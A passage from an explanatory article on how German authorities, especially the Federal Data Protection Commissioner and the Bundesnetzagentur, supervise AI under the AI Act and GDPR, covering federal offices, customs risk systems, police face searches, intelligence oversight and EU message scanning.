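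The KI-MIG forbids the chamber to take instructions, and agency staff working for the chamber answer only to its members. However, the directive also requires a separate public budget and members with expertise in data protection. The law's provisions on the chamber do not require such expertise, and they let the chamber use the agency's staff and funds. Simmons & Simmons add that the English wording may require an authority that already existed, although other language versions are more open. A company or public body could raise these points in court to challenge an order.

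When a state's own police force, school or court uses AI, authorities designated under state law supervise it instead of the chamber. The city-state of Hamburg had objected to the 2025 draft, arguing that the constitution requires states to supervise their own authorities, and the enacted law leaves that supervision to them. A state can give this task to its data protection authority, so the state data protection authorities may still gain some of the role they had asked for, but the present law gives the BfDI no such possibility.

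When a case affects the responsibilities of the BfDI or the state data protection authorities, market surveillance authorities must involve them and tell them about planned measures. When a company tests an AI system in the Bundesnetzagentur's regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment, the competent data protection authority assesses the use of personal data. The data protection authorities cannot veto the Bundesnetzagentur's decisions under the AI Act.

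Supervision under the law is weakest for federal tax and customs authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that one of them is breaking the AI Act in administering taxes or duties, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can take any enforcement action. If the two do not agree by a deadline the agency sets, the ministry, which is also the suspected authority's superior, takes over supervision of the case. The BfDI does not need the ministry's consent to supervise data protection in the same authority.

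### Access to documents and technical tests

Article 77 of the AI Act gives additional powers to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the BfDI counts itself among them. A provider of a high-risk system has to document how the system works, what data went into it and how well it performed in tests. A data protection authority often lacks this information when it examines a complaint.

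The original article let such a body request the documents directly, as long as it informed the market surveillance authority. Since the amendment of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the request goes to the market surveillance authority, which must hand over the material and obtain it from the provider or user if necessary. The BfDI therefore now depends on how quickly that authority acts. But the amendment also widened the BfDI's right of access, from documentation on certain high-risk uses to any information or documentation under the act that it needs for its work. It left the BfDI's GDPR powers intact, so the BfDI can still demand information directly from a federal office that it supervises.

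If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has violated fundamental rights, the BfDI can ask for a technical test of a high-risk system, but it must give reasons. Under *Article 77* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the market surveillance authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the BfDI. The article does not allow the BfDI to seize the software and test it alone.

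According to an earlier BfDI note, summarised by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, data protection authorities are also to learn of serious incidents and may see non-public entries in the EU's database of high-risk systems. They receive annual reports on how law enforcement authorities use remote biometric identification.

### An example from the asylum system

Suppose the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees buys software from a German company to judge whether documents in asylum applications are reliable. This is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Several authorities would have to examine it:

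| Question | Authority | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company lawfully train the software on personal data? | State data protection authority | GDPR |
| Are the training data suitable, and is the software accurate enough? | Chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur | AI Act |
| May the federal office process applicants' documents in this way? | BfDI | GDPR |
| Can staff understand and overrule the result? | Chamber and BfDI | Both |

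Now a lawyer notices that the software rejects birth certificates from one country unusually often and complains to the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency forwards the complaint to the chamber and, because it concerns personal data, also to the BfDI. The BfDI can demand the case files from the federal office and ask the chamber for the company's technical documentation. If these documents are not enough, it can request a test in which the software judges documents known to be genuine or forged, so that testers can compare error rates by country.

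The two authorities would use the result differently. The chamber would ask whether the company had tested its product properly and whether the office was using it as instructed. The BfDI would ask whether the office was treating applicants fairly and keeping accurate data about them, and whether officials were really deciding or just confirming the software's suggestions. A system can pass the chamber's examination and still fail the BfDI's, because the office needs a legal basis for each use of an applicant's data, even if the software is very accurate.

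Before acting against the office, the chamber would normally have to give the interior ministry, which oversees the office, a chance to comment. The chamber and the BfDI can both issue orders, but neither can fine a federal authority. If they disagreed about the human role in the decision, the KI-MIG would offer no binding way to settle the dispute. In practice, a BfDI order to stop processing the documents would end the software's use, regardless of the chamber's view.

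If the company built the software on its own general-purpose model, such as a large language model, the European Commission's AI Office would supervise the company, while the chamber would still supervise the federal office as the user. By the same rule, the AI Office is responsible under the AI Act for a chatbot like ChatGPT, where OpenAI develops both the model and the product.

In its opinion for the Bundestag of March 2026, the BfDI (2026) described the AI Act and the GDPR as complementary. The AI Act sets requirements for the product, and the GDPR determines whether and how far anyone may process personal data. Each law can influence how authorities interpret the other, so the BfDI considered effective enforcement possible only if the authorities cooperate. The EDPB has been working on guidelines about this overlap, now jointly with the Commission, and BfDI staff are helping to write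 them. In its report on 2025, published in May 2026, the BfDI said the work was still in progress.

The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because technical standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The requirements will now apply to sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

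If the federal office puts its software into service before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes the design, the high-risk requirements will not apply until 2 August 2030, the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities. Until then, the chamber could do little about poor accuracy unless the software fell under one of the act's bans. The BfDI could act from the first day because the GDPR already applies.

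### Moving the supervision of business to the BfDI

The federal government also wants the BfDI to supervise data protection at private companies. Hennemann, like Specht-Riemenschneider before him, is open to this. He called it "zweckmäßig" (expedient), according to *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*, but expected a corresponding increase in staff. The extra staff would matter because rising complaints already strain the office, and it would become responsible for companies of every size and trade, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

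The state governments and the state data protection authorities reject the move and would rather improve cooperation within the federal structure. That would keep supervisors closer to small local businesses, but it would require the authorities to agree on questions that have divided them, such as whether a language model contains personal data.

Under centralisation, all AI companies based in Germany would have the same data protection authority and the same interpretation of the GDPR. A Hamburg company could lose the advantage of its state authority's more lenient view of language models. The BfDI would gain the power to investigate these companies' training data, order them to stop processing it and fine them. The Bundesnetzagentur and the AI Office would keep their tasks under the AI Act, and the Irish authority would still take the lead on OpenAI.

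## AI in federal offices, police and intelligence services

The BfDI already supervises federal authorities' use of AI, regardless of what happens to the supervision of business. Its powers depend on the authority. It can order the Federal Employment Agency to stop using a program. It can inspect an intelligence service's files and object formally, but it cannot give the service orders.

### Language models in ordinary administration

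The guidance for federal offices began with joint papers of the DSK. In the Hambach Declaration of April 2019, the DSK said that AI must not turn people into objects. It also said that AI must serve legitimate purposes, be comprehensible, avoid discrimination and use as little data as possible, and it called for clear responsibility and technical standards. In May 2024 it added practical guidance for organisations that choose and use AI applications, advising them to settle the purpose and the legal basis first. In June 2025 it announced further guidance, which recommends technical and organisational measures for developing and running AI systems (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2025).

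The BfDI published its handout for the federal administration, *KI in Behörden* ("AI in public authorities"), in 2025, the same year as its consultation on language models. It covers chatbots and other systems built on such models. The handout is not binding, but the BfDI also inspects federal bodies, so a body that ignores it takes a risk.

The GDPR places most duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. If a ministry runs a model on its own servers, the ministry is responsible. If it rents a chatbot, it normally stays responsible, and the company providing the chatbot follows its instructions. But if the company also uses officials' prompts to improve its model, it is pursuing its own purposes and needs its own legal basis. Often several firms supply the model, the software and the servers, and Loschelder's *Handreichung der BfDI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the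 handout, lists the division of responsibility between them among the difficulties. The BfDI also thinks AI requires re-examining the concept of responsibility.

Public authorities have more difficulty than companies finding a legal basis for processing personal data with AI. The GDPR does not let them rely on legitimate interest, the basis AI developers usually invoke, when they perform their tasks. They generally need a statute that gives them the task and permits the processing, and most such statutes predate language models. The BfDI says that many of these statutes do not fit how AI systems work, and it wants the legislature to pass specific ones for AI. Until then, it tells authorities how it interprets the existing law.

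Personal data memorised by a language model can cause problems even for an office that has never trained one. A chatbot may output a stranger's personal details by accident or after a deliberate attack. It may also combine harmless details in a way that reveals someone's health or political views, which the GDPR allows an office to process only in narrow cases. Requests to access, correct or erase personal data in the model itself are as hard to fulfil as the falsely accused teacher's request.

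Most of the recommendations Loschelder reports are meant to prevent these situations. Offices should anonymise or pseudonymise personal data, counteract bias with recognised methods and regularly simulate attacks on their own systems. They should consider whether a provider uses European data centres. Where possible, they should also choose smaller models, which are less likely to memorise personal data. That is sensible for many federal tasks, such as sorting letters, which rarely require the largest models. But a smaller model may make more mistakes, and the GDPR also requires accuracy.

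In 2025, BfDI staff extensively examined a language model that can help employees of the Federal Employment Agency, the largest federal authority, draft replies to general enquiries from citizens. They looked mainly at the legal basis for training the model on the agency's data and at how to anonymise or pseudonymise those data.

The BfDI calls its advice to the agency successful, but the specific results it reports concern cloud services. One cloud application now processes data only in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The agency also excluded hyperscalers, the very large and mostly non-European cloud companies, as subcontractors because foreign security authorities might force them to hand over data. The BfDI's report contains neither an approval of the language model nor an objection to it. The restriction to general enquiries probably made the case easier, because staff can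 explain which documents to bring to an appointment without opening anyone's file, but would need the file to answer a question about someone's benefits.

### Scores and automated decisions

When a model drafts a letter, an official still decides what to send. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it.

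In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this article to SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the two companies could have divided the work so that neither was responsible for the result under Article 22.

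The SCHUFA ruling also matters to federal offices, although Hesse's data protection authority supervises the company. Having an official routinely confirm a program's score may not be enough to keep an office outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The BfDI has said it will watch for automated decisions of this kind in a new customs system.

The customs unit that fights illegal employment is to use this system, called OIDA, to help choose which businesses to inspect. OIDA analyses data from sources including the states' tax authorities, the pension insurers' data office and the customs administration. Employers and workers do not learn that the software has assessed them, so they can hardly challenge the assessment in court. To compensate, the law requires the customs administration to obtain the BfDI's agreement on the risk indicators and parameters.

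If customs wanted its software to treat a high share of foreign workers as a sign of illegal employment, the BfDI could refuse to allow it before the software had flagged any firms. This power is unusually strong for an office that mostly advises before a system starts and intervenes after something has gone wrong. The arrangement under the AI Act is the reverse, because the Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's consent to act against customs in matters of taxes and duties.

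For a second risk system, which the Customs Criminal Office provides for the rest of the customs administration, the authorities must consult the BfDI on the criteria, data and assessment methods but do not need its agreement. The BfDI had asked for its agreement to be required for both systems.

The obvious way to regulate AI in the workplace is a separate law on employee data. In *Grundrechte wahren* (2025), the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) asked the incoming government to complete such a law. Specht-Riemenschneider said in her report on 2025 that she was following the plans for it with interest.

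### Face searches and police databases

After a fatal knife attack in Solingen in August 2024, the governing coalition proposed two new powers that would have let the federal police forces match a person's face against photos and videos on the public internet, and analyse their own databases automatically. The government argued that investigators needed modern tools for material that anyone could view. Supporters pointed to the case of Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group. Police arrested her in Berlin in February 2024 after more than 30 years in hiding. Months earlier, a journalist had found photos of her with a commercial face search engine.

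A face search affects many more people than the suspect. The software converts the suspect's face into a list of numbers, does the same with faces on the internet and looks for close matches. To do this quickly, it normally needs a database of these numbers, mostly from people who have nothing to do with the case. The AI Act bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet. The police would therefore have to search without such a database, which is difficult at best, or pay a company that has one, which would raise the same legal problem.

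Specht-Riemenschneider, who had been in office only a few weeks, criticised the powers as too broad and too imprecise. The Bundestag passed the bill in October 2024, but the Bundesrat refused its consent the same day. In 2025 the interior ministry, now under Alexander Dobrindt of the conservative CSU, revived both powers in new drafts. That June the DSK adopted a resolution on the debate over new security laws, calling strong data protection a precondition for both security and freedom.

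The Federal Constitutional Court had already set limits on automated analysis in February 2023, when it ruled on police laws in Hesse and Hamburg. The court treated the analysis as a separate intrusion because linking existing records can produce new knowledge about people, including witnesses and victims. The more data a law lets the police analyse, and the more powerful the methods it permits, the more serious the danger must be before they may run an analysis.

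The BfDI has similar concerns about P20, the joint modernisation programme of the federal and state police. The programme's core is a shared "data house", which stores each force's records separately but can release some of them to others. A search app can already search the systems of the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and a later version is to include the Central Register of Foreigners and the police information system. The BfDI wants technical safeguards so that an officer can search several databases at once only if the law and that officer's access rights allow it. It also regards running the data house without a clear statutory basis as an unnecessary legal risk. The office describes the talks with the interior ministry as very constructive, although there was still no such statute when it published its report on 2025.

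Analysis software can find more when the police keep records for longer. In 2025 the interior ministry proposed extending the review periods for old records at the Federal Criminal Police Office and letting new entries prolong the storage of old ones. It presented this as cutting red tape and gave the BfDI two days to comment. The BfDI replied that the review periods protect people who have been acquitted or whose cases prosecutors have dropped. The ministry then removed the clause on prolonging the storage of old entries.

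The office's power to intervene is in dispute. The European Commission had opened two infringement proceedings against Germany over the powers of data protection authorities under the EU directive for police and justice. In December 2025 the government introduced a federal police bill that would give the BfDI corrective powers, but only after a formal objection and only for sufficiently serious breaches. According to the bill's explanatory notes, these powers would not include ordering the deletion of data. The BfDI considers this exclusion incompatible with EU law because deletion is often the only way to end a breach. It welcomed the bill's requirement for regular inspections of covert surveillance.

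### Oversight of the intelligence services

Germany has three federal intelligence services: the BND for foreign intelligence, the BfV for domestic intelligence and the MAD for the military. The government wants to take data protection oversight of them away from the BfDI. The main candidate to replace it is the Independent Control Council, which already supervises the BND's surveillance of communications.

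The argument for a transfer is that it would avoid duplicate inspections. This has some merit for the BND, which both bodies inspect. The BfDI replied that the government could solve the problem more simply by relaxing the legal limits on what the two bodies may tell each other, so that they could coordinate their inspections.

The BfDI's main argument against splitting the oversight concerns people who never find out that a service holds data about them. They cannot complain or sue, and the Constitutional Court expects independent oversight to compensate for this. The BfDI says that it alone can see all the systems that the federal police and intelligence services use, so it can follow a file that moves from the BfV to the police. A split would make this harder. Specht-Riemenschneider called the plan potentially the greatest defeat for data protection law so far. The Bundestag left oversight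 of the MAD with the BfDI when it reformed the MAD law in 2025, but government representatives had already announced that they wanted to change this too.

The dispute has become more important because the services are gaining powers. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed an amended version of the government's intelligence reform by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions (Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). All the votes in favour came from the governing parties. Nina Warken, the Chancellery minister responsible for the BND, had presented the bill as the largest revision of intelligence law (Hausding, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, 2026). The government wanted to strengthen both the BND and the BfV and to meet requirements of the Constitutional Court. The new powers include secretly entering homes, blocking data flows and disabling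 servers (beck-aktuell, *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen*, 2026).

The reform also regulates the services' use of AI. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, argue that the bill uses the urgent security situation as a kind of magic formula to escape established requirements for responsible state decisions. They also find it hard to understand why the legislature set different limits for the two services, since they think the BfV should have the stricter limits of the two. Kelber (2026), in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent*, objected in July to combining unprecedented powers with weaker rights for the people affected and weaker independent oversight.

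Hennemann has continued this opposition. On 6 October 2026 he said that AI also needs stop signs and expressed concern about two government bills, according to dpa-AFX's *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026). These were evidently the intelligence reform and the planned restriction of the Freedom of Information Act, since *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* reports that he criticised both that day. *Hennemann warnt vor Aushöhlung des Informationsfreiheitsrechts* (2026) covers his warning about the freedom of information plans. These could make it harder for journalists to find out what software the state uses, although they are not an AI law. In November the BfDI called them legally questionable, according to Reuter's *Dobrindts Pläne sind „Angriff auf die Pressefreiheit“* (2026).

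### Scanning private messages

For years, the BfDI has also opposed the EU proposal that critics call Chat Control. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse and for adults approaching children. Software can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints. Finding new images or suspicious conversations requires AI that estimates what a picture or text contains, and these estimates are sometimes wrong. If a program wrongly flagged one harmless picture in a thousand, a service carrying a billion a day would produce a million false alarms daily.

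A provider would have to break end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, or scan messages on the user's phone before encryption, a method known as client-side scanning. Kelber opposed the proposal as mass surveillance without suspicion, and Specht-Riemenschneider kept that position. The office accepts the aim of fighting child abuse but considers general scanning disproportionate. It also warns of serious security gaps and of people censoring themselves because they feel watched.

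At the end of 2025 the Council of the EU agreed on a position without compulsory scanning. The BfDI said that this met its main criticism and hoped that compulsory scanning was finally off the table. It still objects to several other parts of the draft:

- The draft allows voluntary scanning but contains no legal basis for it in data protection law, which the BfDI considers essential.
- Providers would have to report to a new EU centre. The BfDI fears that this would push them to treat voluntary scanning as a duty and to develop more intrusive technology, including client-side scanning.
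- App stores might have to check every user's age. The BfDI accepts age checks only where a specific risk justifies them, and it rejects AI methods that require users to submit photos of themselves.

The Commission, the Council and the European Parliament began negotiations in mid-December 2025, aiming to agree on a final text in 2026. The BfDI advises the German government and works through the EDPB, but has no vote in the negotiations.
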